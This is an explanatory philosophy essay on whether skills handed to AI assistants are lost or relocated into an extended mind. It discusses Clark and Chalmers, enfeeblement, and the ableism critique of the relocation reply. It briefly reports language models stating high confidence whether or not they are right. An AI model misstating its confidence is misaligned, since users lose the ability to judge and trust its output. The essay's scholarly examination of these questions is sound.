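# The Extended-Mind Reply to the Loss of Human Skills to AI

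## What is the worry about lost skill, and what is the extended mind?

People who hand a task to an AI system often stop practising it, and skills tend to fade without practice. This fading is called deskilling. One reply to the worry about deskilling draws on the view, held by some philosophers of mind, that a tool can literally be part of a person's thinking. On that view, a skill handed to AI has moved into a larger system made up of the person and the AI, so it has not been lost. Opponents of this "relocation reply" answer that people need certain abilities of their own to direct their own lives, however well the larger system performs.

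Suppose a software developer has worked for a year in a code editor with an AI assistant. She describes what a program should do, the assistant writes most of it, and she reads the result and asks for changes. She finishes more work than she used to, and the work is at least as good. One weekend she starts a small personal project on an account without the assistant. She could have done the job easily a year earlier, but she hesitates over the syntax and takes twice as long. Her unaided skill, meaning what she can do without the AI, has fallen. On Monday she has the assistant back and is again a better developer than she has ever been. Has she lost anything?

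### Enfeeblement

For one developer with a hobby project the loss, if it is one, is small. Some writers on AI risk fear that nearly everybody could lose nearly every skill this way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how this could happen. Companies that replace workers with AI outcompete those that do not, so the replacement spreads. People also give up one function after another out of convenience. Partly because of AI, society's problems move faster and grow more complicated, until the only workable way to deal with them is to rely on AI even more. Once machines do almost all intellectual work, and eventually the physical work too, people have little reason to learn anything difficult. They forget how to do things and how their civilisation works, and they no longer control it.

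The three authors, all at the Center for AI Safety, call this condition enfeeblement, meaning the loss of human competence and self-reliance through long dependence on capable machines. They expect it to happen through "a gradual slide into dependence" rather than a coup. They suppose that society provides for people who have lost their jobs, so enfeeblement need not involve poverty.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, goes further and imagines an artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do a wide range of human tasks) that acts in humanity's best interests and decides better than people do. If the machine chooses better jobs, diets and partners for people than they would choose for themselves, anyone who insists on choosing must accept a worse result, and fewer and fewer people will insist. Their capacity to decide then weakens from lack of use, as Krook compares skills to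 muscles. In the end, people must either submit to the machine's choices or do worse by making their own.

Much AI safety research aims to build systems that do what people want and serve their interests. If Krook is right, this problem would remain even if that research fully succeeded.

Krook likens the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a judge transfers a person's decisions about money and personal life to a guardian. The example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her affairs from 2008 to 2021. The comparison fits only partly, because Spears went on touring and performing during those years. The court removed her authority to decide, but many of her abilities stayed intact. An enfeebled population would have roughly the opposite problem, since it would keep its legal right to decide but have little ability to decide well. Krook also assumes that no reward can make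 up for lost autonomy, but someone who would happily trade a few decisions for better health could reject that premise. Both works describe a possible future, and neither shows how far skills really decline when AI does the work, which is an empirical question.

The worry is far older than computers. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, in Fowler's 1914 translation, Socrates tells how Theuth, the inventor of letters, presented writing to the Egyptian king Thamus. Theuth promises "a recipe for memory and wisdom", in the version that *Plato on Writing* reproduces. Thamus expects the opposite, because he thinks people who learn to write will stop exercising their memory and trust instead in external marks "which are no part of themselves". They will also read widely without instruction, and so will seem to know much while knowing little.

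Thamus complains that a skill will decay and that the decay will be hard to see, because the person with the book still looks wise. Both complaints apply to the developer. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back, but this complaint is weaker now that people can question an AI assistant and get a new answer each time.

People often tell such stories to make fun of the worry, since writing turned out rather well. Sam Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, told Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, that the worry has been raised so often that anyone raising it again should have a good explanation of why this time is different. Gilbert also separates the incentive to use a faculty from the capacity to use it. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but people can still memorise them. His demand for an explanation is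 fair, but his distinction leaves open whether a capacity that someone could rebuild with practice helps when they are suddenly without a map.

### Cognitive offloading

Psychologists call what the developer does with her assistant, and what Thamus's subjects would do with letters, cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that changes the information processing a task requires, making the task less mentally demanding. Examples include setting a phone to announce an appointment and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. The definition is deliberately broad and doesn't imply that offloading is good or bad.

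Older tools took over fairly narrow mental tasks. A notebook stores information, a calculator does arithmetic, and a map helps people find their way. Pillay observes that AI also lets people offload summarising and analysing information, generating ideas and making decisions. Risko told Pillay that offloading was beginning to reach "the things we thought were cognitively ours".

In the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Artifacts*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins argues, following Michael Cole and Peg Griffin, that a tool of this kind lets its user do a task with different skills, which is not quite the same as amplifying the user's ability. Someone who writes a thing down and reads it later has done a memory task by writing and reading, without getting a stronger memory. Hutchins adds that the skills people use with a tool tend to become highly developed, while those the tool displaces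 may atrophy. For the developer, this would mean that her ability to specify a program and read code has grown while her ability to write it has shrunk. Hutchins is one of the founders of the view that thinking is spread over people and their tools, so one can hold that view and still expect people to lose skills.

### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Offloading describes what people do. It does not tell us where the thinking takes place, and on this the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, made a radical proposal. (A footnote explains that they put their names in order of how strongly they believed it.)

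Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in the imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Experiments by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showed that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to place it. A future player might have a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does, and most people would agree that the implant does part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job in the same way, differing only in that it is outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers argue that excluding the button for that reason assumes the point in dispute, which is whether thinking can take place only inside the head.

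They generalise from this to a rule that philosophers now call the parity principle. If part of the world works as a process that we would readily count as cognitive if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. The person and the external thing act on each other and form a "coupled system" that does the thinking. Removing the external part makes the system less competent, just as removing part of the brain would. This last point matters to the debate about skill because it would make the developer's failure without the assistant, on her bad weekend, no more evidence of a lost skill than the failure of a person with part of the brain switched off.

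An obvious objection is that real thinking must be portable. On this view, a mind is the set of resources a person can bring to any problem anywhere, and a gadget that can be left at home is an extra. Clark and Chalmers partly accept this, but they think reliable coupling between person and tool matters most. If a calculator is always there when its owner needs it, it belongs to the owner's basic equipment. Occasional separation doesn't change this, since brains also lose capacities temporarily, in sleep or drunkenness.

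Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processing to beliefs, with the example that made the paper famous. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes new information and looks up old information. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory.

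One could object that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. "The Extended Mind" argues that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of everything Otto does, just as it would be pointless to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. The paper also describes a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inward, whose notebook wrongly gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there. The two men act on different beliefs although nothing inside them differs, so the belief cannot be wholly in the head.

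Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- Constancy: when the notebook holds relevant information, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- Easy access: he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: on retrieving the information he accepts it at once.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

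Clark and Chalmers regard constancy, easy access and automatic endorsement as crucial. They call past endorsement "arguable", since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception, without ever consciously accepting them. The fewer of these features there are, the less apt it is to speak of belief, and in intermediate cases there may be no definite answer. In 1998 they thought that the Internet would probably fail on several counts for most users, but that another person could qualify. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might store some of the other's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility.

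Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to the self. On their account, Otto is a system that includes his notebook, and interfering with a person's surroundings may in some cases be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

### Extended, embedded and distributed cognition

A reader can accept everything observable in the story of Otto and still reject the conclusion. The usual alternative is embedded cognition, the view that people rely heavily on their surroundings to think but that those surroundings are not part of the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) locates the disagreement with extended cognition here, since extended cognition holds that some of the environment is literally part of the agent's mind. On the embedded view, Otto has a poor memory and a good notebook, and the developer has a weaker skill and a good assistant.

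Distributed cognition shifts the unit of study from the individual to the group. Its classic case comes from *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995), which describes the navigation team on a US Navy ship. Near land, the team has to keep establishing where the ship is. One sailor sights a landmark through an instrument, others pass on and record the bearing, and another plots it on a chart. Nobody carries out the whole computation or follows all of it at once. Hutchins had set out to study how individuals think in natural settings, and he saw how much of the thinking was spread across the group only after his first period at sea.

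Hutchins therefore treated the team, with its charts and instruments, as a single cognitive system. A group organised in this way has abilities that could not be predicted from knowing its members. Some unexpected effects are unwelcome, since in his computer simulations of groups, more communication did not always improve performance. Even one person working with a tool has cognitive properties "radically different" from those of the person alone.

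Otto stays at the centre of the mind that his notebook extends, whereas the ship's team need not have a centre. Miłkowski and colleagues therefore describe the two approaches as differing in level of analysis, and they doubt that science gains much from asking which one is true. The choice matters more for the question of what the developer has lost. If her mind extends into the assistant, the skill of writing programs is still hers. If she and the assistant are a hybrid system, a person and an AI considered as one unit in the way that Hutchins considered his team, then the skill belongs to the unit, and she is one component of it.

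### The relocation reply and the counterargument

Clark still defends the extended mind and now applies it to AI. He told Pillay that people would do better to see themselves as extended minds, because they would then treat AI tools as part of themselves and take an interest in how the tools work. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that we assume users have the expertise to tell when the AI is wrong, but that people acquire expertise through the effort that AI now spares them.

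According to the relocation reply, a skill that someone hands to AI moves into the combined system of person and AI, and we should look for it there. On this view, the developer who struggles without her assistant has lost no competence, just as Otto still has beliefs even though he keeps them in a notebook.

Self-government is the ability of a person or a people to direct their own affairs by their own judgment. According to the counterargument, it requires that they can tell whether a tool they use is working well, overrule it in a given case, and carry on without it or with another. A hybrid system of humans and tools may be highly competent even if no human in it can do these things.

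## Why might handing skills to AI be no loss?

The relocation reply moves quickly from a view about where minds end to a verdict on what the developer has lost. In steps, the argument is:

1. A tool that is well enough integrated with a person's thinking is part of that person's mind.
2. A person's competence at a task is what the whole of that mind, tools included, can do.
3. With her assistant, the developer writes programs at least as well as she used to write them alone.
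4. Therefore, her competence at writing programs has not fallen.

The premise about integrated tools is metaphysical, since no measurement of her work could confirm or refute it. The argument also depends on her assistant being integrated closely enough, by something like the conditions that Clark and Chalmers drew from Otto's notebook. The premise about her performance is empirical, and one could test it by comparing the programs she writes now with those she wrote a year ago. The premise about competence is largely evaluative because it concerns what she deserves credit for, although it looks like a definition. Two mathematics teachers could agree about where minds end and still disagree about allowing calculators in an exam. In *Distributed learning*, Heersmink and Knight (2018) take up this problem for schools, asking how teachers should educate and assess a cognitive system made up of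 a person and artefacts.

Clark's writings support giving the developer the credit. In an essay for Edge from the end of the twentieth century, he predicted that software agents that had developed alongside a person would soon count as part of her. It would then be false to say that she uses them, just as she does not use the parts of her own brain. If that is right, ignoring the assistant when we measure her competence would be as odd as ignoring her visual cortex. In a later book, which *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes, Clark adds that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". The person remains the core of the larger system, so it is natural to call the competence hers.

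Even if all of this is true, it does not answer the developer's question of whether she has lost anything. It shows only that her competence, counted in a certain way, is as great as before. To reassure her, a defender of the reply has to add that someone whose competence has not fallen has lost nothing that matters. This premise is also a value judgment, and it is easy to leave out.

### Taking tools into the mind

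Much of the reply's optimism comes from an earlier debate about the internet. Around 2010 the writer Nicholas Carr argued that heavy internet use was making people distracted, lazy and worse at critical thinking. Clowes (2013), in *The Cognitive Integration of E-Memory*, asked how far such a conclusion depends on a prior view of the mind. E-memory is his term for the digital systems, from phone cameras to search engines, that people use to record, store and retrieve information alongside or in place of their own memories.

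Clowes argues that if the mind stops at the skull, as the embedded view holds, then we seem to lose whatever we hand to a device, and we end up less knowledgeable and less autonomous. On the extended view we lose nothing, because we are incorporating the devices into ourselves. He counts this as a reason to prefer the extended view, though he grants that the embedded view only suggests that we are diminished and may not strictly imply it.

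Clowes also questioned whether some e-memory systems are proper parts of anyone's mind, because they actively reorganise what they store, largely independently of their users. This doubt bears on AI because an assistant that writes whole programs acts much more independently than the photo libraries and search tools he was considering.

The philosophers Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza took up the argument in 2022. They hold that people actively add tools to their cognitive repertoire and can become smarter by doing so, according to *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (Cassinadri and Fasoli, 2023). In a companion piece, *Mind embedded or extended*, Lavazza draws on transhumanism, a movement to improve human beings through technology, and on related posthumanist thought. He concludes that the extended view is morally and socially more desirable than the embedded one.

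In a 2025 article, Clark considers whether the internet and AI might erode wisdom and make human creativity all but obsolete. He answers, in a passage quoted by an UnHerd essay, that apparent deficits in the brain may be "the careful husbanding of our own on-board cognitive capital" rather than losses. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* quotes the same article's description of the brain as "unconcerned about where and how things get done". Clark thinks the brain is good at finding and exploiting whatever help its surroundings offer. A driver whose navigation app is always available and rarely wrong will arrive whether the directions come from the phone or the hippocampus.

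Some evidence from brain imaging fits this picture. Transformer describes an experiment at University College London in which people had to remember to do something later. When they set an external reminder, the part of the brain that normally reflects future plans was less active. A brain that stops holding what a reminder already holds avoids duplicate work, even if the scans alone might suggest a decline. But the experiment measured activity during a task, so it cannot show what happens to an ability that someone stops using for years.

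Clark's metaphor also carries a condition, because to husband a resource is to save it for something. The developer who stops memorising syntax is husbanding her abilities if she thinks harder about what her programs should do, but not if she just thinks less. Clark's claim that deficits need not be losses is compatible with either outcome, and finding out which is more common would require looking at what people do with the effort they save.

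The UnHerd essay raises the practical objection that power supplies fail and hackers attack. Its more interesting objection is to Clark's view of what minds are for. If thinking is mainly a way to predict the world and reach one's goals efficiently, it matters little where it happens. But people also value making a quick joke, running through a poem they know by heart, or staring at a crossword clue until the answer comes. If an AI supplied the joke, the poem and the answer, they would still have lost something. One can agree with this, and so reject the premise that undiminished competence is all that matters, without taking any view on where the mind ends.

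### The precedent of writing

Optimists usually argue that people have made this kind of exchange before, when they took up writing. Cassinadri and Fasoli observe that writing let people do complex mental work that would have been impossible without it, which helped make complex civilisations possible. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* adds that diagrams, notebooks, calculators and digital information systems also took part in human thinking long before AI did.

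Clowes doubts that there is much of the "unaided" human memory that psychologists often contrast with digital memory, since people have always learned to remember within some culture and with the help of its tools. He suggests asking instead how one technological culture of memory gives way to another. The same reasoning applies to programming. A year ago the developer had no AI assistant, but she already depended on manuals, error messages, and a good deal of code that other people had written. If she is worse off now, the reason cannot simply be that she depends on something.

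This is a good correction to the idea that people's skills were purely their own before AI arrived, but the old and new positions still aren't equivalent. The developer could once do a job without AI, whatever else she relied on, and now she struggles to.

The success of writing also supports a weaker conclusion than the relocation reply needs. Even if Thamus was right that people who learned to write came to remember less, they may still have gained far more than they lost. That would make writing worthwhile, but it would not show that nothing was lost. Those who argue that AI's gains will outweigh its losses should say which gains and losses they mean, because they cannot infer them from one earlier exchange that went well.

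It is also unclear whether AI belongs on the list with books and calculators. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes that the answer depends on the kind of thinking people offload. The comparison is fair for looking things up or following a fixed procedure, and offloading these tasks is often sensible. But it misleads when people offload integrative reasoning, which means bringing material together, building an argument and weighing it, because no earlier tool could do this for them. They may then skip the effort that would have taught them to reason.

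Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that no existing word describes what happens when someone creates something with generative AI. They call it "midtended", placing it between ordinary intended creation, in which the person steers the whole process from within, and an extension of the person's thinking. A notebook contains what its owner put there, whereas a developer who asks generative AI for a program receives much that she never had in mind.

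In earlier writings that *Enacting Media* quotes, Clark stresses that external structures work to complement what individuals can do. Pen and paper complement a mathematician because paper holds many figures steady, which brains do badly, while the mathematician decides what to do with them. An AI assistant that also makes those decisions is partly a substitute for the mathematician. One could answer that substitution is fine so long as the work gets done, but then the precedent of writing no longer gives the argument much support.

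### Assistive technology

Disability provides a better argument for the reply. In *Learning Disability and the Extended Mind*, King (2016) asks which view of the mind gives the more acceptable account of what people with learning disabilities can do, and takes no position on where the mind really is. Her main example is a student called Dana, who finds it very hard to compare possible decisions in her head. When Dana can draw a graphic organiser, a diagram that sets out the options, she decides as well as anyone.

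According to King, people who hold the embedded view must accept that the more someone relies on a tool, the less of the thinking she does herself. They can admire the results Dana gets with her diagram, but can credit her only for the part her neurons do. They must therefore rate her as less capable than a student who makes the same decision without a diagram. King thinks this is plainly wrong, because assistive technology helps people do more.

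In *Overcoming Deadlock*, Vold (2018) defends the argument and reports King's comparison with a runner who tires after a few miles barefoot but goes further and faster in good shoes. We would say the shoes have made her a better runner, not just a better user of shoes. Students with learning disabilities seem to feel the same way about their equipment. Those with steady access to it in class report being less anxious, more independent and more confident in their abilities.

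Vold also describes a group of people with Alzheimer's disease in inner-city St. Louis who were living alone and coping, even though they scored so poorly on standard tests that they should have been in full-time care. They managed because they had put up notes at home about what to do and when, and labelled photographs of family and friends. Some also kept important things, such as chequebooks, in open view. The tests measured only what the patients could do unaided, so they badly underestimated what the patients could do at home. *Cognitive disability and embodied, extended minds* argues more generally that if thinking is not the work of the brain alone, treatment may depend less on repairing the brain.

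These cases support the premise that a person's competence includes what she can do with her tools. Testing the developer only on weekends without her assistant, and concluding that she had become a poor developer, would repeat the mistake of the memory tests. But the cases give much less support to the claim that she has lost nothing. Dana's diagram gave her a new ability rather than replacing one she used to have. The patients in St. Louis did lose an ability to Alzheimer's disease, and labelling the photographs did not change that.

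The comparison with running shoes also has a limit. A runner in good shoes is still running. A taxi would get her there sooner, but it wouldn't make her a better runner. An AI assistant can resemble the shoes or the taxi, depending on how much of the work its user still does, and measuring how quickly the user finishes a task won't show which.

### The moral premise behind the argument

Cassinadri and Fasoli think the argument about Dana contains a mistake that affects the whole dispute. They start from the claim, which the philosophers Matthew Barker and Mark Sprevak defended in 2010, that no available evidence can settle whether an external tool is part of a thinking process or only a cause that acts on it. Some defenders of extended cognition have therefore tried to settle the question with ethics. They argue that we should count Dana's diagram as part of her mind if doing so would be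 morally better. Cassinadri and Fasoli call this strategy the "extended cognition moral narrative".

They object that the moral advantage does not come from the extended view. Suppose the embedded view is correct, and Dana does less of the thinking than a classmate who decides in his head. The classmate then deserves more credit for that piece of thinking, but it does not follow that Dana is worth less or that we have pushed her to the margins. That conclusion requires the further premise that a person who does less alone, or who depends more on outside help, is in a morally worse condition. King and Vold need this premise for people with learning disabilities. Clowes, Farina and Lavazza need it for everyone, since without it a person who hands work to a tool would have no reason to feel diminished.

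Cassinadri and Fasoli call the added premise ableist because it treats the able-bodied, independent person as the standard and dependence as a defect. They say that defenders of the extended view first accept that depending on a tool is a lesser way to live, and then avoid applying that judgment to disabled people by counting the tool as part of the mind. If we drop the premise, this second step is unnecessary, and we can describe Dana as someone who uses a tool with skill. They add that even the most capable people's independence depends on a long history of support from other people and from their surroundings.

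The charge is somewhat unfair to King. She wanted to stop others from underrating people like Dana, and one can object to an inaccurate assessment without believing that dependence is shameful. But whatever her motives were, the boundary's location does not by itself make anyone better or worse off. Concluding that it does requires another premise, which needs its own defence.

If dependence is not bad in itself, opponents of the relocation reply can't show that the developer is worse off merely by showing that she depends on her assistant. They need to explain what is wrong with this dependence in particular, and their answer should not imply that Dana and Otto can't run their own lives.

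Cassinadri and Fasoli give two more examples to show the differences that a single boundary can hide. Ava and Emma have the same disability as Dana. Ava hands all her planning and decisions to ChatGPT. Emma does not acknowledge her difficulties, works everything out in her head with great effort, and gets poor results. Dana has to organise, update and interpret the information in her diagram, while ChatGPT does almost all of the work for Ava. Yet if both are extended thinkers who complete the same task, they seem to deserve the same credit.

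They do give Ava another kind of credit. She knows what she finds hard and, unlike Emma, has found something that makes up for it. They call this metacognitive credit, for the ability to judge one's own resources and choose well among them. A pilot or surgeon who works from a checklist earns it too. They rely less on memory than a colleague who works without one, and are less likely to make a mistake.

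Ava's case is the closest to the worry about AI. King's argument is persuasive because Dana so clearly makes her own decisions. If the same argument shows that Ava is just as good a decision-maker, it proves too much. King and Vold could reply that Ava's software is not integrated closely enough to be part of her mind, but Cassinadri and Fasoli point out that neither says how close the integration must be. A criterion that included Dana's diagram but excluded Ava's software would presumably have to depend on how much Ava still does herself, and extending the boundary of the mind was supposed to make that question unnecessary.

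In an earlier critique, written alone, Cassinadri (2022) attacked four of Farina and Lavazza's moral arguments. One was that the extended view better protects people who depend on tools. Cassinadri objected that it does so only if we assume that full moral status belongs to people with sophisticated mental capacities, so that those who lack them must get some from their tools. Farina and Lavazza replied briefly in *Why There Are Still Moral Reasons to Prefer Extended over Embedded* (2022), maintaining that the extended view remains preferable because it is more inclusive and more progressive. Inclusiveness here means roughly leaving room for many ways of flourishing and for people to make their own choices, and progressiveness means accepting positive change. Their reply does not address the charge of ableism, which appeared later.

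Even if Farina and Lavazza are right that the extended view is more inclusive, a defender of the relocation reply could not use this point without arguing in a circle. The defender would be recommending the extended view because it spares us from regarding tool users as diminished, then offering that same view as proof that they are not diminished. Cassinadri and Fasoli instead recommend first describing as accurately as we can what the person and the tool each do, and only then judging whether the arrangement is good.

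### Does it matter where the mind ends?

Believers in extended cognition and embedded cognition can agree about everything that happens during the developer's weekend without the assistant. If Barker and Sprevak are right, the two sides would also agree about any further observation. One side says that part of her mind is missing and the other that she has left a good tool at work, but neither description settles whether she should be concerned.

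If anything, the extended view gives the developer more cause for concern. Vold reports the philosopher Neil Levy's principle that, other things being equal, interfering with the external props someone thinks with is as serious as interfering with their brain. Stealing Otto's notebook would then be more like kicking him in the head than like stealing his gym bag. Vold's real example is the Alzheimer's patients, who leave their notes and labels behind when they move into hospital and often become much worse. On the extended view, the move is comparable to new brain damage. (Anyone who believed that the patients relied heavily on their notes would surely expect the decline, though Vold thinks the embedded view struggles to explain it.) By the same reasoning, a company that withdraws the developer's assistant removes part of her mind, so a defender who tells her that the skill is still hers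 must also tell her that someone else can take it away.

Philosophers can also worry about lost skill or accept it whether they think the mind is extended or embedded. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, approach education through extended cognition, but they argue that generative AI risks reducing students' cognitive activity because it is likely to substitute for it. Cassinadri and Fasoli lean towards the embedded view and are content for pilots to remember less and use checklists. Heersmink (2017), in *Extended mind and cognitive enhancement*, likewise separates the consequences of such tools for brains, cognition and culture from the question of how they relate to personal identity.

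Another problem with the premise about performance is that it compares the developer and her assistant only with the developer alone a year ago. The pair does at least as well as she did then. But a colleague might have the same assistant and also have kept in practice. On the extended view, each of them is part of a larger system made up of a person and an assistant. The colleague's system can do everything the developer's can, and it can also write programs when the service is down. So even by the extended theorist's own standard, the developer has less competence than she could have had.

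Clark could fairly answer that practice takes time, and that the developer may have spent that time learning something more useful. This may well be true of many people. But it is an argument about whether she made a good exchange, and a believer in embedded cognition could make the same argument.

Levy has a weaker version of his principle, which Vold also reports, and it suggests a better approach. It holds that altering a person's props is as serious as altering their brain only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to one apply to the other. This version works whether or not the props are part of the mind. We can treat skills similarly, by asking what made a skill worth having and whether we still get that when an AI exercises it.

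Losing a skill to AI is no loss if people valued it only for its results, as they do with many skills. Someone who used to know forty telephone numbers wanted to be able to ring people, and a phone that stores the numbers serves that purpose better. Likewise, if the developer cared about her skill only because she wanted working programs, she has little reason to worry about losing it. But if she enjoyed writing programs, or was proud that she could, the assistant's programs don't replace that, much as looking up the answers to a crossword doesn't replace solving it.

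She may also have used her skill to catch the assistant's mistakes. A skill used this way is a poor one to hand over to the assistant, because whatever causes the assistant to make a mistake may also cause it to miss that mistake. She could use a second AI to check the first, but she would then need a way to tell whether the second was any good.

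## Does an AI assistant qualify as part of its user's mind?

The relocation reply depends on the premise that a well-integrated tool is part of its user's mind. Someone who accepts this for Otto's notebook may still doubt that the developer's assistant is integrated well enough. In *Memento's Revenge*, a reply to critics of the 1998 paper, Clark applies the conditions from Otto's case to other candidates. He concludes that an implant that rotates Tetris shapes meets them, but a book in his home library and Google on a mobile phone do not. An AI assistant shares features with both the implant and Google, so we have to examine each condition separately.

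### The 1998 conditions

Constancy requires that the tool be reliably available and that its user typically turn to it. The developer's assistant easily meets this condition on working days, and Clark and Chalmers would not disqualify it over one weekend's absence. Most people rely on AI less than she does, and less than Otto relies on his notebook, which he checks before saying that he doesn't know something. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys from late 2025 in which 21% of American workers did at least some of their work with AI and 31% of adults interacted with it several times a day.

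Otto also carries his information with him. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* points out that a phone without a connection may be useless to someone who relies on online information, so the information has to be available, not just the device. Similarly, the developer's editor is on her own computer, but the model that writes the code runs on a company's machines. Distance alone does not seem to matter. The same paper imagines a person whose hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory, sits in a jar on the other side of the planet and exchanges signals with the rest of the brain over the internet. If the person remembered things as well as before, we would probably still count the hippocampus as part of their mind. A more awkward difference is that the company can replace the model overnight, so that the assistant behaves differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday.

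Ordinary web pages often failed to give easy access, because people had to search them for the fact they wanted. A voice assistant that states Darwin's date of birth does better, and a present-day AI assistant can do the same for far more questions. Access to a whole program is harder to judge, because the developer can have the code in front of her and not understand it. Clark discusses a similar case from the philosopher Terry Dartnall, who observed that having a chip in his head containing a treatise on nuclear physics would not mean he knew nuclear physics. Clark replied that what counts is whether the retrieved information guides a person's reasoning and behaviour as a memory would. An address guides Otto as soon as he reads it, but the developer can run two thousand lines of code that don't guide her reasoning at all. The assistant therefore meets the condition of easy access for short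 answers and for code she can follow, but it is doubtful whether it does for the rest.

Of the four conditions, the assistant most clearly fails past endorsement, because the developer has never before seen most of what it gives her, let alone accepted it. The 1998 paper left open whether to require this condition, and "Memento's Revenge" lists only the other three.

Dropping the requirement of past endorsement has strange results for beliefs. Without it, a man who accepts whatever his assistant tells him about tax law seems to have believed the whole tax code before he asked a single question. Clark himself saw little value in an analysis that credited him with knowing everything in an encyclopedia because he had bought it and kept it in his garage. The assistant might also give different answers depending on how a question is worded, which would make it unclear what the man believed beforehand.

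A defender of the relocation reply can answer that a skill is not a belief. Writing programs is more like rotating Tetris shapes than like knowing an address, and nobody required the Tetris player to have accepted each rotation in advance. This seems right, so failing the past endorsement condition does not necessarily disqualify an assistant. The defender still has to account for automatic endorsement, the condition Clark used to exclude Google.

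### The dilemma over endorsement

Clark says the user must accept what the tool provides more or less automatically, usually without examining it critically, and must trust it about as much as a clear memory. The developer reads what her assistant writes and asks for changes, so by this standard the assistant is not part of her mind. If she accepted all the code without reading it, the assistant would come much closer to qualifying.

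It is odd that a tool should become part of someone's mind when she stops checking it. Margondai and colleagues see a conflict between what the 1998 conditions require and what sensible use of AI requires. Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but people should check a language model, because it gives little sign of when it is wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models' stated confidence was 80 to 100% whether or not they were right. (Newer models may do better, but the argument depends only on there being some errors that users can't easily spot.) They conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended".

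This creates a dilemma for the relocation reply. If the developer checks the assistant's work carefully, the assistant looks like a talented colleague whose advice she takes. She gets good programs, but we would not normally say she has a skill because her colleague has it. If she accepts the work unchecked, the skill may well have moved into her extended mind, but nobody is supervising the part of that mind that writes the programs, which is just what opponents of the reply worry about.

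Self-government depends on what people are able to do, whereas the dilemma concerns what they actually do. A developer in a hurry may skip checking the AI's work even though she could do it well. The dilemma shows that the conditions for being part of a mind do not ensure that a person can evaluate, override and replace the AI, and that she meets them more easily if she doesn't use this ability. It does not prove that a person with an extended mind must lack the ability.

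One reply is to deny that people accept their own memories unchecked. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian pointed out that the brain evaluates memories as it retrieves them, accepting some and rejecting others. He meant this as an objection to extended memory, because he assumed that Otto accepts what is in his notebook without evaluating it. According to *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark replied that information from the notebook goes through the same automatic, unconscious checks as information from memory. On his view, the notebook would be disqualified only if Otto had to examine it consciously.

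A user can also rely on an AI without either accepting its output blindly or inspecting it deliberately. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always has her AI navigation app on and doesn't question its directions when everything seems to be going well. Presumably she would notice if it told her to drive into a river. Similarly, an experienced programmer may skim her assistant's code and stop at a line that looks wrong, without having set out to look for mistakes. If this counts as an automatic check, the assistant could be part of her mind while she still supervises it to some extent.

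This improves on the simple dilemma, but it works only if the automatic checks are good enough. An unreliable memory often feels doubtful, whereas a faulty program can look as neat as a correct one. More importantly, the programmer's feeling that a line looks wrong comes from years of writing code. If that skill fades, the feeling may stop coming, and she will have no way to notice its absence. The taxi driver may already be in this position. Telakivi and colleagues suppose that her navigation skills would be negligible without the app, so she would spot the river but perhaps not a route that took ten minutes too long.

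The escape is therefore most useful to people who have kept much of the skill they hand over. That makes it an odd defence of the relocation reply, which was supposed to reassure people who have not kept much of it. How well people with fading skills catch an AI's mistakes is an empirical question.

### Deception and vigilance

Tools need checking for deception as well as for honest mistakes. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that diaries, compasses and other tools for thinking occupy a shared space in which other people can interfere with them. As Clark reports the argument, information inside the body needs less and less checking because it passes between parts that have evolved to cooperate, while outside the body others may gain by deceiving us. People using external tools therefore have to be on their guard, like a cat that stops and looks hard while crossing a lawn even when the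 way seems clear. Sterelny concludes that this need for vigilance marks a real boundary between those tools and the mind. He also doubts that such tools lighten the brain's work, since being on guard takes effort.

In a later paper, Sterelny is more conciliatory and grants that the extended-mind picture is "not false". He treats extended minds as limiting cases of scaffolding, meaning all the resources that people build into their surroundings to support intelligent action.

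Clark accepts that people are open to manipulation but denies that they always guard against it. In experiments on change blindness, people watching a film clip often miss large changes to a scene while they attend to something else, and stage magicians exploit the same weakness. Clark thinks this supports the extended-mind thesis, because people who often rely on their surroundings without vetting them are treating those surroundings much as they treat memory.

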